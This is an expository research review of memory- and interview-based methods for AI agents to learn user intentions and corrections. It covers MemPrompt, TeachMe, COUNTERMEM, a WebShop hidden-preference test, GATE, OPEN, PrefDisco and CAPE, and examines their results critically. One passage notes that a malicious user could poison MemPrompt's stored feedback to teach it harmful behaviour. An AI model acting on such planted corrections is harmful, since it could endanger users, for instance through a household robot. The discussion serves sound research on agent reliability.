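MemPrompt's direct forerunner was FBNet, which Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to Repair*. FBNet corrected scripts, which are lists of the steps needed to reach a goal. One script for seeing an alligator allowed a person to drive to the zoo and get into the car in either order. The user's feedback was "Get in a car before driving", and a specially trained model turned this into an edit to the script. The researchers wanted general principles that would apply to other scripts, so they asked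 the crowdworkers who wrote the feedback to explain each error as they would to a five-year-old.

FBNet produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time when it received the right feedback, compared with 3.5% for a model that received none. Its rate fell to 3% when the feedback was meant for a different script. The researchers also tested FBNet's memory on 72 scripts made by altering earlier ones, for example by replacing a bus with a train. It made the expected edit 16.7% of the time with retrieved feedback, 22.2% when given the right feedback directly, and 6.9% without feedback. MemPrompt needs no trained corrector because GPT-3 can follow a clarification in its prompt.

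### Results on word questions

Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt on two sets of word questions. For the lexical questions, GPT-3 had to give a synonym, an antonym, a homophone, a definition or an example sentence. For the scrambling questions, it had to restore a word whose letters had been rearranged or mixed with other characters.

A program, not a person, acted as the user and supplied a clarification prepared in advance when GPT-3 got a question wrong. The researchers compared MemPrompt with GPT-3 on its own and with a "growing prompt", which included as many of the latest corrections as would fit, relevant or not. The table gives the proportion of questions each system understood correctly.

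| Question type | GPT-3 alone | Growing prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Antonym | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Homophone | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Example sentence | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Definition | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **All lexical** | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Anagram, first and last letters kept | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Anagram, two letters kept at each end | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
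| Rotated letters | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Inserted characters | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reversed word | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **All scrambling** | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On the lexical questions, most of the improvement came from including corrections in the prompt. The growing prompt, which involves no search for relevant notes, raised the score from 0.37 to 0.80, and MemPrompt's retrieval raised it to 0.98. On the scrambling questions, retrieval did no better overall than the growing prompt.

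The growing prompt cost about three times as much to run and could not exceed GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Later models accept far longer prompts, so including every correction is more practical now than it was in 2022.

The near-perfect lexical score is also partly due to how the researchers produced the questions. They wrote 15 templates, three phrasings for each of the five types, and inserted different words. "What is akin to musician?" and "What is akin to zigzag?" come from the same template. Once GPT-3 had misread a template and received a correction, the memory contained what it needed for every other question of that form, so the substantial rise in accuracy within 300 questions is unsurprising. The test shows that GPT-3 could use a retrieved clarification, but it provides little evidence about phrasings that nobody had corrected.

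Madaan and colleagues did not score the answers to these questions, because they observed that GPT-3 was almost always right once it had understood what was wanted. One of their printed samples is an exception: MemPrompt correctly understands that it should give a homophone of "seeder", but answers "said". Scoring would also have been difficult because the reference list contains at least one bad answer. It gives "made" as the homophone of "mane", where MemPrompt gave the better answer "main".

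Another experiment came closer to adapting to one person. The simulated user mixed English with Hindi or Punjabi, for example using the Hindi word "ulta" to ask for an opposite. GPT-3 misunderstood at first, but after the user explained the phrase in English, it answered later questions with the same phrase correctly. To match these questions with earlier ones, MemPrompt compared spelling instead of embeddings, counting the letter changes needed to turn one question into another.

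### How often users clarify

Real users will not correct every misunderstanding, so the researchers varied how likely the simulated user was to offer a clarification. On the lexical questions, accuracy rose faster when the user clarified every error than when it clarified half. In tests of moral judgement, frequent clarification also helped early on, but the systems with less feedback gradually caught up as their memories filled. GPT-3 without a memory stopped improving after about 200 questions.

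This is encouraging for a method that depends on users' patience, because one correction can serve many later questions. But the program skipped errors at random, whereas people are more likely to notice the obvious ones. A subtle misunderstanding that nobody notices will never enter the memory.

### Different questions that need the same correction

MemPrompt depends on an assumption that Madaan and colleagues write as

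*x*ᵢ ~ *x*ⱼ ⇔ *fb*ᵢ ~ *fb*ⱼ,

where ~ means "is similar to". Their reasoning is that a model with fixed weights will make similar mistakes on similar questions, so the same feedback should correct them. The double arrow also makes the converse claim, that questions needing the same feedback will themselves be similar. Their tests of moral judgement show that this is often false.

In these tests, GPT-3 received a description of a situation, generated a statement of what it was about, and classified the situation as good, okay or bad. The situations came from the data behind Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgement. In one version, GPT-3 described the situation by choosing among ten categories, such as loyalty or harm. In the other, it generated its own phrase, and the researchers chose long descriptions to make the task harder.

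Two of the situations were filling in a false time sheet at work and telling one's parents, while at a party, that one is studying. Both involve lying to authority, but they share almost no words, so a search for similar situations would probably miss the connection.

The researchers first tried to train a better embedding function *f*, one that would give two situations similar embeddings whenever their feedback was similar. For each pair of situations, training reduced the quantity

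(cos(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)) − cos(*fb*ᵢ, *fb*ⱼ))²,

where cos is cosine similarity. The training was unstable, which they blamed on the many pairs of very different situations with identical feedback.

MemPrompt's second method, GUD-IR, uses a smaller language model to generate a rough guess at the feedback a new situation needs. MemPrompt then searches the stored feedback for the entry closest to that guess, rather than comparing the situations themselves. Suppose the memory contains a note about practising to improve one's skills, which came from a story about Tom, who hated skating because he had no sense of balance. The new situation is about Jordyn, who wants to get better at soccer. The two stories look unrelated, but if the guess for Jordyn's story is about practising a sport, it will be close to the stored note. A person can also read the guess to see why the search returned that note.

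With free-text feedback, GPT-3 alone was right 34.4% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among three verdicts. MemPrompt reached 38.5% with an ordinary search and 45.2% with GUD-IR, so more than half the gain came from the better search. With feedback given as categories, MemPrompt raised accuracy from 48.3% to 60.0%, a relative improvement of 24%, which the paper reports as "over 25%".

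GUD-IR requires training the smaller model on situations already paired with feedback, but a new user's agent would have no examples of that user's corrections.

A related system, TeachMe, offers some support for searching the corrections themselves. It answers science questions and stores facts that users supply when its answers are wrong. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, found that it retrieved the right fact more reliably by matching a new question against the stored facts than against the earlier questions that had prompted them.

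Searching by similarity can miss a correction that resembles neither the next request nor a guess about its subject. For example, while an agent is working on one company's accounts, a user might tell it to put the USD symbol beside amounts of money. The same rule should apply when she asks about a company called Beta, though the two requests have nothing relevant in common. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) avoids this search by giving the agent its formatting rules at the start of every task. It supplies other rules when the agent reaches a point like the one where the original mistake could have been prevented. In 71 test scenarios, the full system complied with earlier corrections 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a system that only retrieved similar pieces of past sessions. The full system also rewrote corrections as explicit rules, so better timing was only part of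 the improvement.

### Similar questions that need different corrections

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. In one of the moral situations, a man looked at an old girlfriend's Instagram page and was pleased to find her less pretty than before. MemPrompt retrieved a note on the same topic, looking at someone's social media, with the verdict "good". But the annotators had decided that the situation was about judging people by their appearance, and was bad.

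A higher similarity threshold does not solve this problem, because the misleading note may be the closest match. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from database queries. An agent asked for people aged "at least 18" may wrongly leave out those who are exactly 18, and a stored correction can teach it to include them. If the next request is for people "strictly above 18", the same correction introduces an error. COUNTERMEM therefore saves each correction with the conditions under which it applies, and a trained component can select no memory.

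COUNTERMEM can run both versions of a query and check the results before it stores a correction. MemPrompt cannot check its corrections this way, because only the user knows whether "similar" meant "similar in meaning".

MemPrompt relies on GPT-3 to ignore any irrelevant feedback it receives, which later work suggests is risky. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in certain contexts, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. They put the feedback in the prompt of a small model, Mistral-7B, and told it to apply the feedback only where relevant. On a scale where higher means closer adherence, the model scored 0.677 on requests that the feedback covered, but its behaviour changed by 0.503 on requests where it should not have changed. Asking the model to reason about relevance first reduced the unwanted change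 to 0.246, but adherence fell to 0.402. Training the model on examples of where each piece of feedback did and did not apply gave a better balance, with adherence of 0.563 and unwanted change of 0.150.

### When understanding and answer come apart

GPT-3 almost always answered word questions correctly once it had understood them. On moral questions with categories, the correlation between a correct understanding and a correct verdict was only 0.36. If that figure describes individual questions, understanding accounts for about 13% of the variation in whether the verdict was correct.

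This is partly because the verdicts were hard to tell apart. Madaan and colleagues report that many errors were confusions between "okay" and "good". For example, MemPrompt labelled teaching a child a musical instrument "good" when the expected answer was "okay". Some of the categories also overlap, so choosing "care" where the annotators chose "harm" need not lead to a wrong verdict.

The weak correlation matters because MemPrompt asks users to judge the model's stated understanding, *u*, when they cannot judge its answer, *y*. In the experiments, the simulated user corrected the model only when the answer was wrong, which required information a real user would lack. This makes little difference for word questions. On moral questions, a person who could judge only the understanding would sometimes correct a misreading that had not affected the answer, and would miss a wrong answer if the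 understanding looked sensible. The experiments did not test how well MemPrompt would learn from such feedback.

A moral category is also probably not part of a user's intention. Someone who asks whether it is all right to run a blender at three in the morning wants a verdict. Deciding whether the issue is authority or harm is moral analysis, and the simulated user took its answer from the annotators. Telling GPT-3 that a situation is about "betrayal" also strongly hints at the verdict. The lexical tests were easier, but they are better evidence that MemPrompt recovers what a user meant.

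Madaan and colleagues examined a sample of the free-text cases in which GPT-3's understanding did not match the reference.

- About 30% were correct but worded differently, such as "telling a spouse your true feelings" where the reference had "loving your partner". The verdicts in these cases were still right.
- In half of the cases, GPT-3 had fixed on an unimportant detail. A student who kept forgetting spellings and bumping into things needed to see a doctor, but GPT-3 decided that the question was about suicide. Bad retrieval caused 30% of the errors in this group.
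- Another 18% came directly from irrelevant feedback.

Retrieval caused about a third of the sampled errors. The memory therefore caused some misunderstandings and prevented others, but accuracy improved overall.

### Corrections from actual people

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested TeachMe with only eight people, all from their own organization. Each person spent an average of 19 minutes correcting the system's reasoning on five questions, using between two and three actions per question. TeachMe's accuracy on 26 other questions about the same five facts then rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

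One of the seven involved a question about which creature uses gills. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon before teaching. Afterwards, it retrieved a user's true but irrelevant remark that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, which changed its answer to penguins.

These results show that people can write corrections that help with new questions, but TeachMe's users were acting as teachers, so it's unclear whether people can do this without knowing the answer. MemPrompt relaxes the requirement that users know the answer, but it was tested only with feedback taken from annotations, a weakness it shares with much of the later research.

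Madaan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one user at a time, although they describe applying one user's feedback to another's question. Sharing feedback would go wrong if a poet usually wanted words that sound similar and everyone else wanted synonyms. Decision Context handles such conflicts by recording who made each correction. It follows the current user's own rule if there is one, and otherwise the majority's. If there is no majority, it applies no rule.

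MemPrompt also assumes that feedback is honest. A malicious user could teach it something harmful, which would be especially dangerous if the system controlled a household robot. Honest mistakes can do damage too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to repeat errors in the records they retrieve, and sometimes make them worse.

Withdrawing a mistaken claim may not be enough to undo its effects. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that save users' claims in their notes and then fail on later questions because of them. With one agent, the failure rate on later questions in the same domain was 36.3% if nobody corrected the claim, 33.6% if the user withdrew it in conversation, and 30.3% if the user asked for the notes to be changed. MemPrompt's table only grows, and Madaan and colleagues describe no procedure for replacing an entry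 when a user changes their mind, a problem that later systems address.

Stored corrections can contain personal information about the users who made them. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a user who explains that an "interesting" movie means one with romance in it. Storing this would help with the next recommendation, but if the memory is shared between users, it could also reveal that person's tastes to others.

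## A shopping test with hidden user preferences

Yang and colleagues, whose position paper grouped HLA with MemPrompt, also built a shopping test in which users leave some of their preferences unstated. It was an early attempt to measure how much worse an agent does when it misses one. They used the test to compare five agents, including one of their own, but not HLA or MemPrompt, so the results don't show whether either system works out what people want.

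### The argument and the grouping

Yang and colleagues released the paper in February 2024 and published it that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. They argue that an agent should align with its user's intentions, the way its environment behaves, and the limits on its own time and money. An agent that understood Ruth's request perfectly could still fail if the restaurant's website had changed, or if it spent twenty dollars on computing for one booking.

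They observe that a single instruction often leaves out personal preferences and safety concerns. An agent then has to work these out over several turns by asking the user, learning from what happens after it acts, or both.

Few tests at the time required this. Of the 19 benchmarks Yang and colleagues reviewed, 17 had no user intentions for the agent to discover. The other two, WebArena and RFUniverse, defined intentions but stated them to the agent. Yang and colleagues mention a few robot simulators in which an agent must ask a person about a vague goal, but they found almost nothing similar for agents that work on websites and other software.

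In the same review, Yang and colleagues sort existing methods by which of the three things each is designed to align with. They describe HLA and MemPrompt in a single sentence, saying that both interact with humans over several rounds to "solicit authentic human intentions". Five other systems come under the same heading. In three of them (CAMEL, AgentVerse and DyLAN), several language models play roles and discuss the instruction with one another without further input from the user, so the heading covers much more than drawing intentions out of people. The review did not measure how well the methods did what they were designed to do.

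### Ten artificial shoppers

The test is a modified version of WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products collected from Amazon. In the original, an agent receives an instruction written by a crowdworker, searches the shop, and buys one product. Yang and colleagues invented ten users and gave each one 50 consecutive instructions.

Each user has a basic preference that corresponds to a product attribute. One of them wants cruelty-free products, but expresses this only indirectly. Every instruction from this user includes the sentence "I cannot care enough for the cute creatures in this world." The agent has to decide what that implies for the purchase, if anything. The 500 instructions are of three kinds:

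- In 298, the basic preference matters. This user asks for a 60-count toner for sensitive skin at under $50, and the toner should also be cruelty-free.
- In 97, it doesn't matter. A request for a nightstand that is easy to install means only that.
- In 105, the basic preference matters and the agent must infer another one from earlier instructions. The user asks for eco-friendly face towels "based on my purchase preference from history". In the published example, nine of the last ten instructions mention sensitive skin or hands, and the tenth is for grey trousers. The right towels are therefore eco-friendly, cruelty-free and suitable for sensitive skin.

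Only about a fifth of the instructions require the agent to learn anything from earlier rounds. In most of the others, the clue is in the instruction itself. Even the requests that depend on history include a reminder to check it, so the agent doesn't have to notice that something is missing. Ruth would be unlikely to remind her agent to check what she said on Monday.

The "purchase history", which the agent can open by clicking a button, lists past instructions rather than what the agent bought, so a bad purchase does not distort later inferences. The agent can search, click and reason, but it cannot ask questions, and the user says nothing after giving an instruction, even to explain what was wrong with a purchase.

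Yang and colleagues made two more changes to the shop to test their other principles. Search results now depend on the agent's previous clicks and the preferences of 30 shoppers simulated by ChatGPT, and a counter records how much time and money each task takes.

### An agent that remembers what worked

Their own agent extends ReAct, a common method in which a language model alternates between writing down its reasoning and taking an action. They added a memory, which works as follows:

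1. After a task, the agent keeps the record of its actions if they earned a high reward.
2. A language model reads the record and marks the key actions, those that helped to complete the task.
3. The agent stores these actions with the instruction that led to them, in a separate memory for each user.
4. When a new instruction arrives, the agent finds the most similar earlier one and uses its key actions as a first plan.

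This memory works much like MemPrompt's, except that it stores actions that scored well instead of users' explanations. The score depends partly on the hidden preferences, so it gives the agent indirect information about them after each purchase. Ruth's agent lacks this source of information because she doesn't give it a mark out of 100 after every dinner.

The agent measures similarity with BM25, a formula that compares texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rarer words. This works poorly for the face towels because the earlier requests for shampoo and lip balm, which contain the important clue of sensitive skin, share few words with the new request. BM25 is more likely to pick another request that mentions purchase history. That request could still help if its stored plan includes opening the list of past instructions, because the agent might then find the pattern itself.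 Yang and colleagues don't report results separately for the three kinds of instruction, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

### The intention gap

To measure how much the hidden preferences cost each agent, Yang and colleagues also tested it in a version of the shop whose scoring was meant to ignore them. They define the gap as

G_HI = (R_full − R_HI) / R_full × 100%,

where R_full is the average reward when hidden preferences count and R_HI is the average when they don't.

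*Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) explains that WebShop gives partial credit based on how closely a purchase matches the attributes, options and price the user asked for. Suppose an agent buys a toner that meets the three stated requirements for pack size, skin type and price, but not the unstated requirement that it be cruelty-free. If the reward is the share of requirements met, the agent earns 0.75 when all four count and 1 when only the stated three do. The formula gives (0.75 − 1) / 0.75, or −33%.

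The paper says that agents should score higher when hidden preferences don't count, which would make the intention gaps negative under its printed formula, but every intention gap it reports is positive. The researchers most likely calculated (R_HI − R_full) / R_full and printed the two rewards in the wrong order. They don't seem to have just dropped the minus signs, since an appendix includes a negative value for the equivalent gap in dealing with the environment. The appendix also contradicts itself about whether the scoring in the second version of the shop leaves out the hidden preferences.

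Even with the sign corrected, an agent with a small gap may still be bad at recovering preferences. An agent that met half of the stated requirements and half of the hidden ones would earn 0.5 in both versions and have no gap. The gap measures how much worse an agent does once hidden preferences count, so it is useful only alongside the reward and success rate.

### What the agents achieved

Yang and colleagues compared their agent with four others. ReAct has no memory of earlier tasks. ReAct-SC samples three possible answers from the model and takes a vote. Reflexion reflects on its failed attempts and tries again. LATS searches through many possible sequences of actions, which was so expensive that the researchers ran it for only one of the ten users. All five used versions of GPT-3.5. A task counts as a success only if the purchase meets every requirement, including the hidden ones.

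| Agent | Average reward (out of 100) | Success rate | Intention gap | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.3 | 8.0% | 11.7% | $0.013 |
| ReAct-SC | 49.9 | 7.4% | 14.4% | $0.039 |
| Reflexion | 44.4 | 13.8% | 22.5% | $0.045 |
| LATS (one user) | 52.4 | 10.0% | 18.5% | $5.508 |
| Yang and colleagues' agent | 51.9 | 9.6% | 6.7% | $0.014 |

The paper says its agent had the highest average reward and success rate. The table contradicts this, as does an earlier paragraph, which says LATS had the highest reward and Reflexion the highest success rate. The LATS result is weak evidence because it comes from only five purchases, 10% of one user's tasks. But even without LATS, Reflexion succeeded on 69 of the 500 tasks and the paper's agent on 48. The paper's milder claim, that its agent offers the best balance, is easier to defend because the agent earned nearly the highest reward and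 cost about as much as ReAct.

The gap of 6.7% is the best evidence that the memory helped with hidden preferences. If the printed formula does have its terms reversed, the published figures imply average scores of about 56.2 for ReAct and 55.4 for the memory agent when hidden preferences didn't count. On that reading, the memory gave no advantage in ordinary shopping but a lead of 1.6 points once hidden preferences counted. The effect is small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

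Reflexion had the widest gap but made the most perfect purchases. Its other purchases must have been poor, averaging about 36 points compared with 46 for ReAct's. Which agent is better depends on the shopper. Someone whose skin reacts badly to most products gains nothing from one that meets only three of four requirements. But Reflexion reached its success rate by trial and error, using the reward from each attempt, and a real customer would have to return the failed purchases.

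No agent succeeded on more than 14% of the tasks. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-3.5, so the low scores are weak evidence of how hard it is to infer preferences today.

### The missing comparison

Yang and colleagues did not test the methods they had classed as aligning with human intentions. They left this for future work because, they say, involving people and adapting the methods to the shop would take great effort. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence for the claim about HLA and MemPrompt, which remains a judgement about how the two systems work.

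MemPrompt would be easier to adapt to a shopping test than HLA, which was built around cooking tasks and would need extensive changes. A simulated customer could respond to a bad purchase with "I only buy cruelty-free products", and the agent could store the remark for the next request. Comparing this agent with one that remembers only successful actions would show how much it helps to store the user's own words.

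No later study appears to have tested HLA and MemPrompt against each other, in this shop or elsewhere. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it compares the ideas rather than the two systems. It tested agents that could ask a question before acting, receive a correction afterwards, do both, or remember nothing. One of its two tests used a new online shop, where the agent chose among three products or bought nothing. The users were simulated.

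*AcCoRD* (2026) reused WebShop's products but gave the agent a customer it could talk to. GPT-5.1 played the customer in 100 shopping scenarios, averaging about five preferences each. The customer revealed some preferences only if the agent asked. Others were impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that was out of stock, and the customer would accept an alternative only after hearing about the problem. A few did not exist until the agent mentioned something relevant. For example, a runner might want carbon-fibre plates in her shoes only after learning that some shoes have them. Yang and colleagues' silent users could not form new preferences like this, because nothing the agent found could change what they wanted.

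Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was the strongest of the five models tested. At best, it satisfied every preference in 29% of the shopping scenarios. No model satisfied more than 30% of the preferences that depended on the agent mentioning something first.

The scores for ordinary unstated preferences were much higher but are harder to interpret. With standard prompting, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the customer no messages in at least half of the shopping runs it completed. Across all its completed runs, it still satisfied 71% of the preferences the customer would have revealed if asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically sent two messages and satisfied 80%. Many products presumably have the features customers want anyway, so an agent can often satisfy a hidden preference without discovering it.

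## Interviewing the user before a task begins

The agents in Yang and colleagues' shopping test could not question their customers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, by contrast, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview a person and then predict that person's decisions. They call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. An agent that had interviewed Ruth about restaurants could choose tables for her without asking each time, if the interview had covered what matters to her.

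### From questions to a specification

GATE has two stages, and GPT-4 handled both in the experiments. In the first stage, GPT-4 receives a prompt that describes the subject, such as which online articles the person likes, and includes the interview so far. It writes a question meant to be as informative as possible, the person answers, and both the question and the answer go into the prompt for the next question. In the second stage, the transcript serves as the specification. GPT-4 receives it with a new item, such as an article's title and description, and outputs the probability that this person would say yes to the item.

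Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question:

- **Open questions**, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. One answer can cover a lot, but it takes some thought and may be vague.
- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health. These are easy to answer, and people could add detail if they wished.
- **Generated examples.** The model invents a specific case, such as an article about yoga and mental health, and asks whether the person would read it. The case may be one the person would never have thought of.

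These interviews were compared with two older methods. In the first, people label existing examples, which shows what they would read but not why. In the second, people write a prompt describing what they want, so they can explain their reasons but have to think of everything themselves.

The paper defines a good interview as one that minimizes, on average across people,

α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)).

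Here *s* is the specification and *C*(*s*) is the time and effort the person spends on it. *f* is the person's own decisions, *f̂*(*s*) is the model's predictions from the specification, and *A* is how far the two disagree. The weights α and β set how much *C* and *A* matter. GPT-4 follows an instruction to ask something informative and never computes this quantity. The experiments fixed the time at five minutes and compared the predictions.

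### A short interview about email addresses

In one test, participants explained which strings of text look like email addresses, as if specifying a program to check them. GPT-4 asked one participant whether to allow subdomains and special characters such as plus signs or underscores. The participant allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. GPT-4 then asked about length, and the participant set a limit of 128 characters for each part of the address.

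Suppose the participant's first instruction had been "Accept normal email addresses," and the program now meets one with the username "ruth+travel". Some mail services allow such names, so a model with only that instruction might put the probability of a yes at 0.9. With the transcript, it might put it at 0.05. If the participant says no, the probability the model gave to the correct answer has risen from 0.1 to 0.95. (The instruction, the username and the probabilities are invented, but the questions and answers are real.)

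The two answers still leave gaps. They don't settle whether capital letters matter, for instance, which another participant had a view on.

### Results with 388 participants

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people and tested three topics: online articles, email addresses, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Each person used one method for up to five minutes, then answered yes or no to a set of test items. Between 19 and 31 people used each method on each topic.

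The main measure was based on the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. The researchers tracked how much this probability rose after each minute and took the area under the curve, so methods that learned quickly scored higher. The measure counts only improvement over GPT-4's predictions before the interview, so guessing what most people would say does not raise the score. Participants also disagreed often, and the entropy of their answers averaged 0.77 bits per item, where 1 bit is an even split.

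All three kinds of question improved predictions for articles and stolen bread. For email addresses, only generated examples produced a statistically significant gain. Yes-or-no questions beat user-written prompts on every subject, though the difference for bread was not significant. Open questions clearly beat labelled examples for articles, the only subject on which the researchers tested labelling. Gains were smaller and noisier on a second measure that ignores how confident the predictions are. The study supports interviewing, but its groups of at most about 30 people were too small to show which kind of question is best.

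Written prompts fell short because people did not know their own preferences as well as they thought. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. For articles, people rated how well their prompts covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test items and 3.9 afterward.

Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and found yes-or-no questions and generated examples easier. They answered the test items much the same way after an interview as after writing a prompt, so the questions do not seem to have changed what people wanted overall. However, averages may hide differences in how people like to be asked. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of people using an interface that asks such questions, suggests that responses vary more between users than between tasks.

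### Choosing questions by calculation

GPT-4 chose its questions in GATE without calculating how much it could expect to learn from each one. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that does. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect which news articles a person prefers, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN then represents the person's preferences as a set of weights θ, one for each feature. If φ(*x*) lists the features of article *x*, the article's score is θ · φ(*x*), and the probability that the person prefers *a* to *b* is

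*P*(*a* over *b*) = σ(θ · φ(*a*) − θ · φ(*b*)), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Two articles with equal scores each have a probability of 50%. A lead of 2.2 raises the probability to 90%.

OPEN does not know the weights, so it keeps many candidate sets of them. Each possible question *q* asks the person to choose between two options with two features each. OPEN calculates the expected information gain of every such question,

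EIG(*q*) = *H*[θ] − 𝔼ᵧ *H*[θ | *q*, *y*],

where *H* is the entropy of OPEN's beliefs about the weights and 𝔼ᵧ is the average over the possible answers *y*, weighted by how likely each one is. It picks the question with the largest expected gain, and GPT-4 puts it into words and adds sample articles. After the answer, OPEN shifts its belief towards the weights that made that answer likely.

For example, suppose OPEN assigns a 50% probability to a reader loving science and 50% to the reader loving politics, an uncertainty of 1 bit. It could ask the reader to choose between the two subjects, and either kind of reader would pick their favourite 90% of the time. After either answer, the probability of the chosen subject would rise to 90%, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53 bits. If OPEN instead offered a choice between cooking and sport, which neither kind of reader cares about,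 the answer would be just as hard to predict but would not show which subject the reader loves.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles, with about 40 people in each condition. People answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN did best when it both chose the questions and made the predictions, and it predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, they were far more accurate after its own open-ended questions than after questions that asked people to choose between two options. OPEN cannot use free-text answers.

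When participants ranked the ten features by importance, their rankings predicted their choices poorly, so asking people for the weights directly isn't enough. OPEN also can't learn about a feature missing from its list. If a list for restaurants left out the distance from the door, none of its questions would reveal Ruth's dislike of draughty tables.

A language model can also supply the starting estimate. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), before the system had observed any of a person's choices, estimates written by a model predicted those choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed starting point did.

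### When asking makes the answer worse

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested whether models could interview users well when simply told to. They made 10,000 combinations by pairing problems from ten existing tests, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, with simulated users who had preferences about how answers should be explained. Each of 21 models from 2024 and 2025 answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after a conversation of up to five turns, and with the user's full list of preferences.

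A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on every preference *j*. The overall score is Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ, where *g*ⱼ is the grade and *w*ⱼ the importance of that preference, with the weights adding up to 1. To show how much the conversation had helped, the researchers calculated

100 × (*S*_asked − *S*_generic) / (*S*_full − *S*_generic),

where the three scores *S* are for the answer after asking, the generic answer, and the answer with full information. A result of 100 means that asking worked as well as knowing everything, and a negative result means that the generic answer was better.

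The result was negative for 61 of the 210 model-test pairs (29%). Results ranged from −50.4 to 40.3, so no model achieved half of the possible improvement on any test.

The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when models had to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more helped on social reasoning and hurt on mathematics and science, so simply telling a model to ask more would not fix the problem.

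In one case, the simulated user was a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who needed help with a percentage problem about students at a party. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generic answer was correct and scored 2.82 out of 5. It earned top marks for its clear steps and the lowest marks for having no diagrams or gardening analogies. When the model asked her questions first, its answer scored lower. Her profile contains 23 preferences, too many to ask about one by one in five turns.

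Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% of problems solved with a generic answer to 61.8% when models were given the full preferences and 60.1% when they asked for them. Two thirds of the drop occurred without any interview, so tailoring the answer itself reduced accuracy.

These results depend on preferences that language models generated. Three annotators judged which preferences were relevant to 20 of the problems, and agreed only moderately. The paper also reports that the annotators matched their own majority 61.5% of the time, but with three people making yes-or-no judgements, that average cannot be below 66.7%. The figure may instead be how often the models' selection matched the majority. If so, the selection was poor, since guessing would match about half the time.

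Another experiment shows that an interview can make a model's result worse even when the answers are good. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 interviewed a simulated developer about 189 programming tasks and wrote up what it learned. A model then translated the write-up into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The simulated developer could see the correct specification, so its answers should have been reliable. With GPT-5.6 as the translator, the interview raised the share of correct specifications from 59.3% to as much as 65.6%. When Sonnet 4.6 also did the translation, the share fell, whether it could ask up to three questions or up to ten. The errors were mostly in the conditions that a program's output must meet.

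### How much comes from the person?

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, evaluated a system called CAPE on four of the PrefDisco tests. CAPE also chooses questions by calculating how informative they will be, but it first learns which preferences tend to occur together from the complete preferences of many earlier users. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate of the probability that they want formal definitions, and may ask about those next.

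After five questions, CAPE achieved 77% to 87% of the improvement possible with full information. A small language model prompted to ask its own questions achieved 18% to 31%. But a baseline that asked nothing and assumed each user wanted what the average earlier user wanted achieved 72% to 82%, so CAPE's questions added only four to six percentage points. Six questions chosen at random would have done as well as CAPE's five.

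Most of CAPE's success thus came from information about other people. The users were again simulated, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would give noisier and less consistent answers.

### Interviews with real people in 2026

Two studies tested interviews on real people, and both found that asking follow-up questions tailored to the person did not improve predictions.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, questioned 317 homeowners about windows and doors. GPT-5.1 asked one group follow-up questions based on their answers, a second group answered a fixed set of questions, and a small third group spoke to professional interviewers. People interviewed by GPT-5.1 spoke 952 words on average, compared with 609 for those given the fixed questions. At the same total cost, the GPT-5.1 interviews revealed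 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 for the fixed questions.

The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and background information and had it predict that person's ratings of advertisements. Accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.743 with GPT-5.1's interviews, 0.742 with the fixed questions, and about 0.73 with demographic information alone. Adding the person's response to one similar advertisement raised accuracy from 0.743 to 0.787, several times the gain from the interview.

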